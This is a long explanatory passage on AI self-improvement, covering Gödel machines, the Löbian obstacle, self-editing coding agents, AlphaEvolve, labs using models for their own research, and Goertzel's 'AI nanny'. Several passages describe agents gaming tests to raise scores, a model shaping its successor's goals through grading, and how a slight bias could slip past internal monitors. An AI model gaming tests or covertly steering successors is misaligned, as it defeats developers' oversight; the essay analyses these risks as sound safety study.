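Jürgen Schmidhuber, a computer scientist, had already designed a machine that rewrites itself only after finding a proof that the change would be an improvement. His *Gödel machine* starts with an ordinary program for its task and runs a second program alongside it to search for proofs. The search begins from axioms that describe the machine's hardware, its code, its goal and what is known about its surroundings. A proof must show that making a rewrite now would achieve the goal better, on average, than leaving the code alone and continuing to search. Once the search finds such a proof, the machine makes the rewrite, which can replace any part of the code, including the proof searcher.

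The machine compares each rewrite with continuing to search, so that it doesn't accept a small improvement when waiting for a larger one would be worth more. It also judges each rewrite by its current goal, so a rewrite that would damage that goal should fail the test. This turns the argument about Gandhi's pill into a working rule. It also closes some of the gap between wanting to keep a goal and being able to keep it, because the machine has to prove what the rewrite will do.

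The guarantee depends on the axioms being correct. If they describe the world wrongly, the machine can prove that a harmful rewrite is useful, and if they state the wrong goal, the machine will keep that goal as it rewrites itself. It also won't make a change unless it can prove that the change is an improvement, which could rule out most improvements that depend on an uncertain outside world.

The search is also too slow to be practical. Yampolskiy groups Gödel machines with methods that consider every possible program up to some length and pick one that is provably better. He describes these methods as optimal in theory but infeasible in practice. There are more than 10³⁰⁰ programs only 1,000 binary digits long. In *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, Wang, Piękos and colleagues approximate the idea with coding agents that test their rewrites instead of proving that they are improvements.

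### The Löbian obstacle

Even with unlimited time, a machine that relies on proofs has trouble approving a successor that also relies on them. Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff describe this problem in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle* (2013). An agent *tiles* if it builds a similar or slightly better agent, which builds another in turn, so the pattern repeats like tiles on a floor. The reference page *tiling agents* on the web forum LessWrong describes the central question as how the original agent can trust that all the later ones keep similar goals.

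Suppose agent A runs a chemical plant and opens a valve only after proving that doing so is safe. It writes its proofs in a theory T, a set of axioms and rules for drawing conclusions from them. A is deciding whether to switch on agent B, which is faster but follows the same rule for opening valves and uses the same theory.

Let φ be the statement "opening valve 17 is safe", and let □φ mean "T proves φ". A knows how B works, so it can prove that B will open valve 17 only if □φ is true. To conclude that this would be safe, A still has to get from "T proves that it is safe" to "it is safe". It therefore needs T to prove

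□φ → φ,

which reads "if T proves φ, then φ is true". A needs this for every action that B might take, including actions that A has never examined, because finding such actions is the reason for building B.

The obstacle is *Löb's theorem*, which *Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* (2020) states for any theory T at least as strong as Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for the whole numbers. If T proves □φ → φ ("if T proves φ, then φ is true"), then T proves φ. A can therefore have its guarantee about valve 17 only if T already proves that opening valve 17 is safe. If T proved the guarantee for every statement, it would prove every statement, including false ones.

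The proof of the theorem is short:

1. A standard technique produces a sentence S that is equivalent to "if T proves S, then φ".
2. If T proves S, it also proves "if T proves S, then φ". It can also verify that it has proved S, so it proves φ. T can carry out this reasoning itself, so T proves □S → □φ.
3. Suppose that T also proves □φ → φ. Combined with step 2, this means that T proves □S → φ.
4. But □S → φ is what S states, so T proves S.
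5. T can verify that it has proved S, so it proves □S. Together with step 3, this means that T proves φ.

The theorem limits what T can prove about itself, but it doesn't show that T is unreliable. Every statement that T proves may be true, and people who use T may have good reason to think so.

*Embedded Agency* treats an agent's future self as another part of its environment. A meets the same obstacle if it wants general assurance that whatever it proves tomorrow will be true, even if it builds no separate machine and changes nothing about itself overnight.

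### A weaker successor

A can approve B if B reasons in a weaker theory, T₀. A reasons in T₁, which is T₀ plus the axiom "if T₀ proves φ, then φ" for every statement φ. A can then prove that B's actions will be safe. Löb's theorem doesn't prevent this, because the added axioms are about proofs in T₀, not proofs in T₁.

B now has the problem that A avoided, because it can't give the same general approval to another agent that uses T₀. Its successor would need a still weaker theory. The designers could start with a stronger theory, using T₂ to justify trust in T₁, T₃ to justify trust in T₂, and so on. An agent that starts with T₁₀ can have ten generations of successors, the last of which uses T₀. Starting with T₁,₀₀₀,₀₀₀ only delays reaching T₀. Starting with a theory that combines all the numbered ones doesn't help either, because its successor would still have to use a particular numbered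 theory, and later successors would have to use lower-numbered ones.

This is an odd way to build a self-improving system, because each generation must be less able to approve successors than the one before it, even if it has faster hardware and better ideas. The weaker theory may still prove everything needed to run the plant, so the loss might not show in the agent's daily work. But the last agent in the line would be unable to approve a successor, even if it found an excellent design.

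Some rewrites avoid the problem. If A only wants a faster sorting program, it can prove that the new program always gives the same output as the old one, without any general claim about what T proves. A could also check each of B's proofs before B acts on it. But A would then have to stay in charge and keep up with B, which limits how much more capable B can usefully be.

### Attempts to get past the obstacle

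Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's paper contains two constructions that stop the descent. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) describes the result as an infinite sequence of agents, each able to justify switching on the next, in which no agent's theory falls below a chosen minimum strength.

Making trust conditional allows a sequence like this. Each agent has a number *n* and a theory consisting of ordinary arithmetic plus the assumption that, unless *n* encodes a proof that standard set theory contradicts itself, whatever theory *n* + 1 proves is true. An agent can check its own number with a finite calculation. If set theory is consistent, no number encodes such a proof, so every agent accepts the next one. But every theory in the sequence also proves that set theory contradicts itself, which is false if set theory is consistent. Each theory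 avoids Löb's theorem only by implying that the chain of trust, which is in fact endless, ends somewhere.

An endless chain of trust can also lead agents to put off their work forever. Suppose an agent has to make sure that somebody eventually presses a button, and may leave the job to its successor if it can prove that the job will get done. The successor follows the same rule, so it will either press the button or find a proof that someone later will. If the agent trusts that proof, it can leave the job to the successor, but every later agent can reason the same way, and then nobody presses the button. Logicians in this field call this the *procrastination paradox*. It suggests that Löb's theorem blocks a kind of trust that agents sometimes shouldn't have.

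*Paradoxes of rational agency* proposes instead that the second agent be allowed only to think, not to act. The first agent then has to judge only whether a particular conclusion justifies a particular action, which is an easier problem. For a machine that modifies itself, this could mean limiting which parts of its source code it may rewrite. The restriction does not solve the original problem of independent successors.

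Another approach uses probabilities instead of requiring certainty. Garrabrant and colleagues' *Logical Induction* (2016) describes an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements, including ones not yet proved or disproved, and revises them as it computes. Its probabilities behave like prices in a market where no trader with a practical strategy can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited loss. One result is a form of self-trust. Roughly speaking, if the algorithm predicts that it will later assign a statement a high probability, it tends to assign it a high probability now. An agent with beliefs like these could rely on its future judgement without having to prove that this judgement is always right.

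That guarantee holds only in the long run, and the agent can't tell how far along it is when it has to approve a rewrite. The guarantee also concerns beliefs about mathematics, so a successor could hold excellent beliefs and use them to pursue different goals. And if the agent accepts a small chance of error at each rewrite, the risk accumulates, which is the problem that made proof attractive.

*Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) finds the same obstacle in the standard logics of knowledge and belief, which most models of agents in game theory, computer science and philosophy use. These logics assume that an agent believes the consequences of its beliefs, believes every theorem of the logic, and believes that it believes what it does. The proof of Löb's theorem uses the same properties, so it also works in these logics once self-referential sentences are added. A logic of knowledge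 also assumes that whatever the agent knows is true, and it then follows that every statement is true. The same happens in a logic of belief if it assumes that the agent never believes a contradiction. The paper offers two replacement logics that avoid this problem, showing that an agent can reflect on its beliefs without contradicting itself. An agent must be able to do this to approve a successor, but this ability doesn't establish what the successor will do.

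More recent work looks directly at whether an agent would choose to modify itself. *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, a set of undated research notes, starts from a 2025 theorem that requires the agent to know exactly which action will be best in future. The notes replace this with approximate knowledge and derive that if the agent is wrong by at most ε, no self-modification should look better than staying as it is by more than ε. But this limit on the error has to hold for every modification the agent might consider, and the error has to shrink towards zero as the agent learns. The notes do not show that the error will shrink in this way, and they state that the result does not guarantee tiling.

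All these results concern successors that keep the agent's goals. *Embedded Agency* describes a harder version of the problem, in which the successor must also be more intelligent than the agent that builds it, yet trustworthy and helpful. No theorem described here covers that case for an agent acting in the real world.

Researchers may be able to avoid the obstacle rather than overcome it. In November 2024, the researcher Abram Demski advertised for help with work on tiling in a post called *seeking collaborators*. A reader commented with a suggestion to keep one level of the system fixed. The learning algorithm would never change, while the AI it trained could become very powerful. That might make it easier to prove something useful about the result, but the system would no longer be a seed AI in Yudkowsky's full sense, because it could not improve its learning algorithm.

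## Do current systems improve themselves as the seed AI papers described?

Today's self-modifying programs mostly follow the pattern that Demski's reader suggested, in which one level changes while another stays fixed. No known system rewrites all of itself, as a seed AI was meant to. But AI systems now do much of the work of improving AI. Coding agents edit the software around a language model, but not the model itself. Search programs look for faster algorithms and better hardware for training models. And AI companies have their current models write code and run experiments for the next ones.

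Yudkowsky pictured a mind made of source code. A language model is instead a neural network whose behaviour depends on billions of numbers, called *weights*, that training adjusts automatically. Neither people nor the model can read these weights as a programmer reads a program. A model can therefore be an excellent programmer, as Yudkowsky hoped, and still be unable to find the part of itself that needs correcting, so changing it deeply requires more training.

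### Agents that edit their own code

A language model by itself only produces text. To repair a large program, it needs other software that lets it open files, run tests and try again after a failure. Programmers call this software *scaffolding*, and the model and its scaffolding together make up a coding agent. Scaffolding is ordinary source code, so a coding agent can rewrite the scaffolding it runs on.

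*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang et al., 2025) describes a system that improves itself as the seed AI papers described. The system keeps an archive of coding agents. In each round, it selects some as parents, and each parent modifies its own code to produce a new agent. The system tests the new agents, adds some to the archive and discards the rest. Schmidhuber's Gödel machine would have needed a proof that each rewrite was an improvement, whereas the Darwin Gödel Machine relies on test results.

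The archive helps with a weakness that Yudkowsky saw in natural selection, which can't plan two changes that are harmful separately but helpful together. A system that kept only its best agent would share this weakness, but a system with an archive can keep an unremarkable agent and build on it later. A model also writes each edit based on the existing code and a rough idea of what the change should do, whereas mutations are random.

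Zhang and colleagues define self-improvement as a coding task in which an agent changes the design of its own components. An agent that gets better at coding should also get better at improving itself, which would be a small case of what Yudkowsky called strong self-improvement. A rising test score would not prove that this is happening, because an editor that never improved could also raise the score for a while by trying many changes and keeping the good ones. Better evidence would be that later agents make better edits than the first agent could have made.

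The Huxley-Gödel Machine, a later system, tries to measure this ability. According to *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), it guides its search by the productivity of a whole *clade*, meaning an ancestor and all its descendants. By this measure, a mediocre programmer can be a better parent than an excellent one if its descendants do better.

The Darwin Gödel Machine cannot change its rules for maintaining the archive and choosing parents, and Zhang and colleagues leave making them editable to future work. Other systems have relaxed limits of this kind. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) credits Gödel Agent and Hyperagents with making the modification procedure itself editable, and with performance gains in more than one field. Live-SWE-Agent changes its own tools while working on a software problem, without a separate self-improvement phase.

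Tests require much less effort than proofs but are easier to fool. An agent may raise its score by exploiting a flaw in the tests, and its descendants inherit the trick. A Gödel machine with correct axioms would reject such an edit because it doesn't serve the real goal.

The more basic limit is that these agents improve only the software around a language model, so Yudkowsky's complaint about Engelbart's project applies to them too. Better scaffolding can bring out ability that a model already has, for instance by making it check its work. But the model itself stays the same, so the gains will probably shrink once the scaffolding makes good use of it, until somebody supplies a better model.

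### Programs that speed up training

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, improves programs other than itself. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) describes how it works. AlphaEvolve keeps a population of programs, each a possible solution to a problem. A language model alters some of the better ones, an evaluator scores the results, and the cycle repeats. The user usually supplies the evaluator, a description of the problem in ordinary language, and a simple starting program.

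Some of the problems concern the computing that AI depends on. *Towards Scientific Intelligence* (2025) lists data-centre scheduling, circuit design, improvements to compiler-generated code, and faster matrix multiplication. Matrices are large tables of numbers, and multiplying them accounts for most of the computing in training a neural network. A faster method therefore reduces the computing needed to train the next model, which could later do AlphaEvolve's editing.

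This is a slow feedback loop that needs people to train the new model and put it to work in AlphaEvolve. The gain from each round may also be modest. Suppose that matrix multiplication takes 60 hours of a 100-hour training run, and a new method cuts that to 50. The run now takes 90 hours, 10 per cent less. The next search starts from the faster method and has fewer improvements left to find, much as Yampolskiy's self-optimizing program runs out of them. The loop could speed up sharply only if the time saved were used to produce models that were much better at finding further savings.

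AlphaEvolve is also limited by the quality of its evaluator. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of how people use the system for mathematical discovery, reports that experts spent many months finding the hidden constraints and the scoring that best guided it towards valid solutions. This is a small-scale example of the outer alignment problem. The experts had a goal in mind but needed repeated attempts to express it as a score, even in mathematics, where answers are unusually easy to check.

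Other groups soon built similar systems. *CodeEvolve* (2025) presents an open-source program that matches or beats AlphaEvolve's published results on five of nine benchmarks. The comparison doesn't give both systems the same computing budget, so it doesn't show which is better. The results do suggest that it is hard for one project to keep a method like this to itself, as Hanson would have expected.

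AlphaEvolve doesn't need to understand itself to do any of this. It can speed up training code without representing that the code will train AlphaEvolve's successor. Its simplest uses fit Yudkowsky's first stage, in which the AI does the work of an optimizing compiler. Its invention of new algorithms fits the second stage, in which the AI understands and improves a handful of components.

### Models that help build the next model

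Using a model for research on its successor comes closest to what Yudkowsky had in mind, because the result can be a more intelligent system. Nearly all the evidence about this comes from the companies doing it. In January 2026, *When AI Builds AI*, a report by Georgetown University's research centre CSET, warned that the public depended on patchy information that companies released voluntarily, and that the existing evidence was not enough to measure or forecast the automation of AI research.

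Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published some of the most detailed figures in *When AI builds itself* in June 2026. Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code merged into the company's codebase that May, up from the low single digits before February 2025. The typical engineer merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain because it measures quantity, not quality.

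Anthropic also asks each new model to make the code that trains a small AI model run as fast as possible while still passing fixed correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 achieved an average speed-up of about 3x in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview achieved about 52x in April 2026. A skilled person would need four to eight hours to reach 4x. The 52x figure depends heavily on how inefficient the starting code was, and Anthropic warns against reading it as a speed-up of real training. Comparing the models is more useful, since they all started from the same code.

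Choosing what to do next is harder to score. Anthropic picked 129 moments when a researcher working with Claude had taken a wrong turn, showed various models the work up to that point and asked each for the next step. A separate copy of Claude, which could see how the session had ended, then judged whether the model or the person had made the better choice. The best model of November 2025 won 51 per cent of the time, and Mythos Preview won 64 per cent in April 2026. But on 127 other moments, when the person had chosen well, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20 per cent of the time. Models are improving at this task, but the test doesn't show that their judgement is better than a researcher's.

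OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reported in September that the company had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", which it defines as a system that works under human direction on clearly specified research tasks, some of which would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, OpenAI's agents were working the equivalent of 3.1 eight-hour days for every day a person in its research organization worked. Before June, the agents had worked less in total than the people did.

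Hours of work are a poor measure of progress, because an agent can spend a day on a useless experiment. OpenAI also reported that, over the previous six months, people had stepped in to help at least once during more than half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours. Researchers were running more experiments than at any time since the company began counting in January 2025, but they also had much more computing power. Very little of what the agents wrote was high-level planning.

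Later in September, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduced a measure of how much AI research AI performs. The measure uses a scale from the research organization Epoch AI. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, the scale runs from AL0, with no AI involvement, to AL5, with no human involvement. At AL3, the AI does large parts of a task under close direction. At AL4, it "leads", meaning it can complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises.

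By this measure, Claude led 26 per cent of Anthropic's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1 per cent in February. More than 90 per cent of the work was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5. The 26 per cent is a share of the work. Claude's share of the progress could be much smaller if people still lead the few tasks that matter most.

### How much faster is AI research going?

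Anthropic's first widely quoted estimate came from a March 2026 poll of 130 employees on its research teams, which asked how much they produced with Mythos Preview compared with having no AI. The median answer was about four times as much. Anthropic thought the true gain was somewhat lower, since developers tend to overestimate how much AI helps them. A LessWrong post, *if mythos actually made anthropic employees 4x more*, objected that staff at AI companies have long reported that the next model changes everything. It quoted a low-confidence guess that the speed-up was about 1.55 times and gave its own guess in the same range.

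METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had similar doubts about an earlier staff survey, which Anthropic used in its February 2026 risk report to argue that the risk was low. Reviewing the report, METR (2026) judged that the survey provided little evidence about the overall level of risk, partly because of its sample size and the way it framed its questions. METR also objected that Anthropic's argument overlooked the possibility of a substantial acceleration before AI research was fully automated.

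Anthropic's own estimates of how much AI speeds up its research rose during the year. In its August risk report, Anthropic said that AI made its research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, reports that the documentation for Claude Opus 5.5, released in September, gave a speed-up of 1.5 times or more. The documentation for a smaller model, Haiku 5.5, gave 1.7 times.

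The most thorough estimate so far is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which draws on about 11 weeks of access to internal data and interviews with staff. METR measured how quickly Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks, rather than how productive the staff felt. It found that since October 2025, scores on Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks had grown 1.9 times as fast as before (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). After accounting for other uncertainties, METR estimated the overall acceleration at about 2 times and thought the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3. Its estimate was higher than the one for Haiku 5.5 because it included models that Anthropic had not yet released.

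An acceleration could have causes other than AI's help. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power for training did not cause it. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's estimate that AI accounts for about 80 per cent of the acceleration, which METR regarded as very uncertain. The index could exaggerate the improvement because it covers tasks that are easy to check, and progress in the comparison period may have been unusually slow.

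Employees gave a far higher figure. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that in informal polls, those using the strongest internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated these answers as very weak evidence. Even if they were right, the company as a whole could be speeding up much less. If AI makes half of all research work 12 times as fast and leaves the other half unchanged, the whole goes only about 1.8 times as fast, because the unchanged half takes as long as before. Computer scientists call this limit *Amdahl's law*. Anthropic says it has already met one case of it, because Claude produces so much code that human review has become a bottleneck.

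Outsiders can't check much of METR's reasoning, because Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information and removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that this made METR's work harder to check, but said that revealing what drives the acceleration could help others go faster. METR's conclusion is still more credible than a company's own figure, because METR had no product to promote and was willing to contradict Anthropic. It found that Anthropic's public risk report of August "overall understates" the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

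### Does the improvement sustain itself?

An intelligence explosion would require the pace of progress to keep rising because each new model speeds up work on the next. A doubled pace is not yet enough, since if a model's score used to rise by one point a month and now rises by two, progress is faster but steady. There are some signs of this feedback. METR found that AI's contribution had grown over time and saw no significant bottleneck that would stop progress in the next 12 months, although its view of the bottlenecks had changed several times and it had little confidence in this conclusion.

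METR's central estimates allow a rough calculation. If progress is now twice as fast as before and AI accounts for 80 per cent of the increase, then the pace has risen from 1 to 2 and would be 1.2 without AI. AI therefore supplies 0.8 out of 2, or 40 per cent of current progress. In the earlier arithmetic, where each gain leads to a further gain *k* times as large, this share corresponds to a *k* of 0.4, and AI eventually adds 6.7 points for every 10 that people contribute. METR's whole range for the speed-up, 1.3 to 3 times, gives a *k* between about 0.2 and 0.5 if the 80 per cent is kept fixed. These values are well below 1, so progress would dwindle if people stopped working.

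This is a snapshot of something that is changing quickly, and it leaves out whatever help AI was already giving before October 2025. It also treats the contributions of people and AI as amounts that can be added together, but when a researcher chooses an experiment and a model runs it, there may be no result if either is missing.

The calculation places Anthropic short of Yudkowsky's fifth stage, where the AI contributes as much as the programmers do. The fourth stage fits in some respects, since AI and people both write code, design experiments and interpret results, and people still do the most important parts better. But the choice of research directions still fits the third stage, in which the AI does much of the work while nearly all progress depends on human creativity. McCandlish reads METR's report as concluding that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to training on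 its own. The evidence therefore fits somewhere between the third and fourth stages, even though Claude writes most of the code.

Yudkowsky's scale fits modern AI only loosely. Its stages describe one AI working on its own code, where an improvement takes effect as soon as the AI installs it. Claude's research improves a different model, which may not exist for months, so Claude gets no more intelligent while it works. Yudkowsky's separate scale of self-understanding fits even less well. Current models can invent and test algorithms, which he placed near the top, but they cannot connect their own intelligence to lines of code, because most of that intelligence isn't written in code.

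Anthropic and Yudkowsky also differ on what "recursive self-improvement" means. Anthropic uses the term for an AI system that designs and develops its own successor fully autonomously, and says this hasn't happened yet. Yudkowsky's idea is about feedback, which is separate from autonomy. A loop that includes people can speed up with every round, so a company could see accelerating returns from AI research well before it reached full autonomy. Full autonomy wouldn't guarantee acceleration either, because the loop could still run out of improvements.

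People can still interrupt the loop while they remain part of it, but slowing it may be harder than stopping one project. In August 2026, OpenAI restricted work on its new model Astra after finding preliminary evidence that it might have critical cyberattack abilities. Over the following week, the computing power allocated to reinforcement learning (training by reward) on Astra-class models fell by a further 59 per cent, but researchers offset about 85 per cent of that decline by allocating more to other models.

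### Why a new training run is different from an edit

When an agent edits its source code, the parts it doesn't edit stay the same. If its goals are in one file and it rewrites its memory store, the goals remain in place, so it only has to check whether the new memory changes how it acts on them. This is why Yudkowsky could imagine an AI checking its rewrites one at a time. Similarly, when a coding agent edits its scaffolding, the underlying model doesn't change, although edited instructions in the scaffolding could still alter what the agent does. A faster method of matrix multiplication should affect the agent's behavior even less, because it is meant to produce the same results in less time.

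When developers train a new model from scratch, however, its weights start as random numbers, and it learns how to behave from examples and rewards. The old model has no file of goals to copy, so developers have to teach good behaviour again. Outer and inner alignment can both fail in the new training run, even if they held in the old one.

The old model can influence its successor by writing examples, grading answers or programming the training environment. It may pass on a fault this way unintentionally. For example, a model biased toward flattery might grade flattering answers slightly higher, and its successor would learn to flatter. A model that aimed to pass on its goals could use the same methods, but it couldn't be certain of success. Gandhi can keep his values by refusing the pill, whereas this model could shape its successor's goals only indirectly, through training.

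The break between models also lets developers correct a fault they notice by changing the examples or rewards before they train the next model, as long as they still control the training. A seed AI with a wrong goal would tend to preserve that goal from one rewrite to the next. Anthropic considers two possibilities for a future in which models build their own successors. Well-aligned models might find solutions to alignment that people have missed, or the rare misalignment in today's models might compound from one generation to the next and become harder to understand. The company says it is least certain about this part of the future, and it has no measurement that would show which possibility is more likely.

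It does measure the behaviour of the agents doing the work. In August 2026, about 30,000 agents were active at any one time on its most-used internal platform. A monitor checked every action before the agent carried it out and blocked about one in 47,000. A second system looked for problems afterwards, including ones that develop gradually across several agents. It flagged roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and about 50 of those reached a person. This monitoring might well catch an attempt to disable a safeguard, but a slight bias spread over thousands of grades would be much harder to see, because no single grade would look wrong.

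## What was the AI nanny meant to do, and would it be easier to build safely?

Goertzel wanted an "AI nanny" to keep watch over the whole world, so that nobody could release a catastrophic technology before people knew how to handle it. He expected it to be far easier to build than a superintelligence that was reliably good for people. He may be right, but a safe nanny might not be far easier to build, because a machine with control of the world needs good judgement about what to forbid.

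### What Goertzel specified

Goertzel sketched a class of systems, not a particular design. A nanny would be about as far above people in general intelligence as people are above apes. It would draw on surveillance systems covering the internet and the physical world, and it would control robots, robot factories, self-driving cars and the automatic systems in buildings. It would choose whichever actions it calculated would best achieve its goals, and its programmers would give it these seven:

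1. Avoid changing its preset goals.
2. Avoid changing its own general intelligence rapidly.
3. Hand control of the world to a more intelligent AI within 200 years.
4. Help abolish disease, involuntary death, and shortages of useful things such as food, water, housing and computers.
5. Stop people from developing technologies that could keep it from achieving its other goals.
6. Avoid actions whose results a strong majority of people would oppose if they knew about them in advance.
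7. Stay open to suggestions from thoughtful people that it may be misinterpreting its goals.

The nanny would have "strong inhibitions" against changing its goals, raising its intelligence and defying a majority, so it could presumably override them for a good enough reason. Goertzel did not explain how it should weigh one goal against another. If a laboratory were developing a weapon that could disable the nanny's robots, and most people wanted the laboratory left alone, the fifth goal would be a reason to close it and the sixth a reason not to. Somebody would have to settle such conflicts before switching the nanny on, or leave the nanny to settle them.

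Goertzel called this level of intelligence mildly superhuman. It falls short of Chalmers's standard for superintelligence, which is to exceed people by as much as people exceed mice, but people still couldn't check the nanny's work, just as apes can't check ours. Turchin, Denkenberger and Green (2019), in *Global Solutions vs. Local Solutions for the AI Safety Problem*, classify a nanny this far above people as a form of superintelligence and expect it to be as hard to control as any other strong AI.

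### The argument from five premises

Goertzel said that his own proposal irritated him, and he compared it to government, which he also found offensive but necessary. Stone Age people could do without government because they were few and had no very dangerous technologies. He thought that the technologies of the coming decades would create a similar need for an AI nanny and provide the means to build one.

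Goertzel had considered alternatives to the AI nanny. The inventor Ray Kurzweil wanted people to give up particular dangerous technologies and keep the rest, but Goertzel doubted that slow-moving regulators could enforce this. The computer scientist Bill Joy and the environmental writer Bill McKibben wanted to give up much more. Goertzel replied that if the United States stopped developing AI, synthetic biology and nanotechnology, China and Russia would probably see an opportunity and not follow suit.

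His own argument has five premises:

1. Nobody can practicably halt the exponential advance of technology.
2. As technology advances, individuals and small groups can do more and more damage with less intelligence and fewer resources.
3. People will become less and less able to monitor technology around the world and prevent disasters.
4. A nanny is a much easier technical problem than an AI that is likely to bring about a good singularity.
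5. Permanent or very long limits on new technology are undesirable.

Goertzel considered the first four likely but not certain. The fifth is a value judgement. He illustrated the second by asking readers to imagine a few hundred brilliant, disaffected young scientists joining forces with terrorists, first with 2011 technology and then with the technology of twenty years later.

The first three premises imply that the danger will grow and that people won't be able to contain it by themselves. A superintelligence with good values might contain it, but according to the fourth premise, a nanny could be ready sooner. Freezing technology permanently might also work if someone could enforce it, but Goertzel rejected that option in his fifth premise. That leaves a temporary nanny, and he concluded that trying to build one is probably a good idea.

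The argument overlooks the possibility that people who can't monitor technology unaided might manage with better tools, which wouldn't have to govern them. The fourth premise also compares the nanny with the wrong alternative. The nanny has to be built before the technologies it is supposed to stop, and one of these is an ordinary, unrestricted AI of about the same ability. A commenter on Goertzel's article made this point, predicting that someone else would be building a general AI while the nanny's designers were still working out how to build theirs.

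Goertzel later conceded something similar. According to *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk* (Sotala and Yampolskiy, 2015), a survey of proposals for making artificial general intelligence (AGI) safe, one problem he acknowledged in a 2012 paper with Joel Pitt is that a dramatically self-improving AI might be easier to create than a restricted nanny. This is compatible with his fourth premise, which concerns only self-improving AI that stays friendly. If both claims are right, a dangerous self-improving AI is the easiest to build, followed by the nanny and then Friendly AI. In that case the nanny would probably arrive too late unless its builders had a long lead.

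### Would safety be any easier?

Goertzel considered two doubts about feasibility, that it might be too hard to build an AI slightly more intelligent than people, and that it might be too hard to turn such an AI into a nanny. He responded to the first by citing a survey at a 2009 AI conference in which a sizeable group of researchers expected human-level AI within a few decades. He thought a determined effort could produce a nanny in about twenty years.

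Goertzel said that the difficulty of building an AI nanny depends on the kind of AI. He expected few problems with systems such as OpenCog, MicroPsi and LIDA, which are modelled on cognitive science and can hold explicit goals. He thought a close copy of the human brain would be harder to turn into a nanny, because its designers might not understand how it represents things. Large language models have the same drawback, because their developers can't read or edit goals in the weights. Goertzel was therefore confident about a kind of AI that has not become the main way to build advanced systems.

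He thought a nanny would be easier mainly because it would not have to keep its goals while rewriting itself into something vastly more intelligent. He believed that such rewriting raised deep philosophical and technical problems, and that creating anything massively more intelligent than oneself involved an almost surely irreducible uncertainty. He considered a nanny, in contrast, "merely" a very large and difficult science and engineering project.

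Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon, who worked at the institute now called MIRI, disagreed. According to LessWrong's page on the nanny proposal, they argued that programming a safe nanny would require solving most, if not all, of the problems of programming a Friendly AI. Yudkowsky divided Friendly AI into three problems, and limiting the nanny's intelligence removes none of them. The nanny needs to make correct decisions, such as which technologies to stop. It needs to learn what people value, or it can't tell what a strong majority would oppose. And learning this must be one of its goals, so that it treats an objection as a sign that it may be wrong and not as an obstacle.

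At first, the designers would avoid the problem of preserving an AI's goals through unlimited rewriting. An AI that doesn't change its own reasoning has no need to prove that its next version is trustworthy, so the Löbian obstacle would not arise in that form. This advantage lasts until the handover, when the nanny has to give up control to an AI more intelligent than itself. People could use the intervening years to solve that problem, which is the purpose of the delay, but the nanny would still have to recognize a good solution or trust the people who claimed to have one.

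Sotala and Yampolskiy were less definite than Muehlhauser and Salamon. They thought a nanny would need precisely specified goals to stop other AIs from taking control and to avoid harming human interests itself. They found it unclear how much easier it would be to specify these goals than those of an AI with more freedom.

Readers of the LessWrong forum had raised many of the same doubts in August 2011, in comments on a short post by the researcher David Althaus, *LINK* (Althaus, 2011). One commenter thought a nanny might be even harder to build than Friendly AI, since its designers would face the usual difficulties and also have to state a specific wish correctly. Another argued that anyone who could preprogram such goals must already know how to write down all of human morality. That goes too far, since a guard can do a decent job without a complete theory of ethics. But a guard's employer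 can dismiss him, which may not be possible with an AI nanny.

The most useful comment distinguished limited intelligence from limited power. The commenter thought that temporarily capping an AI's intelligence was a sensible precaution during development and testing, but that giving a capped AI full control of the world would bring back most of the problems of Friendly AI. Even if the nanny never changed itself, the world would change, and its definitions might no longer fit. For example, Goertzel hoped to live on as several copies, some merged with powerful AI minds. If one of those copies were deleted in 2150, a nanny with a mandate to abolish involuntary death would have to decide whether anybody had died, a question its programmers in the 2030s might never have considered.

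### Goertzel's replies

Goertzel's article answers a long series of objections, including three about how the nanny's goals might go wrong.

Goertzel considered the worry that a nanny might swap its goals for selfish ones, and asked what would make it do so. He said that power corrupts people because of human psychology, not because of a law that applies to all intelligent systems, and that an AI designed to pursue certain goals has no automatic tendency to change them. This is close to Yudkowsky's argument about Gandhi and the pill. Both arguments give a reason to expect that an AI won't change its goals on purpose, but not that its programmers chose the right goals or that training or programming gave it the goals they chose.

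He admitted that misread goals were "a tough problem, without a perfect solution". His safeguard was to make the nanny open to suggestions about what its goals mean, but he accepted that it might misinterpret this instruction and then cling to its mistakes. The LessWrong commenter who worried about changing definitions also saw the opposite danger. If people can talk the AI out of a wrong interpretation, they can also talk it out of a right one, so its openness is a security hole. The commenter suggested that it listen only to a small group of exceptionally good thinkers, provided that they could keep their sanity and values into extreme old age, but this would make those few people the real rulers.

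The objection about power-seeking came from the computer scientist Steve Omohundro, who had argued that AI systems with almost any goal will tend to seek resources and protect themselves. Goertzel answered that this reasoning mainly applies to an AI competing for survival with others of similar strength, and that the nanny would have no such rivals unless someone got past its defences or it met alien minds.

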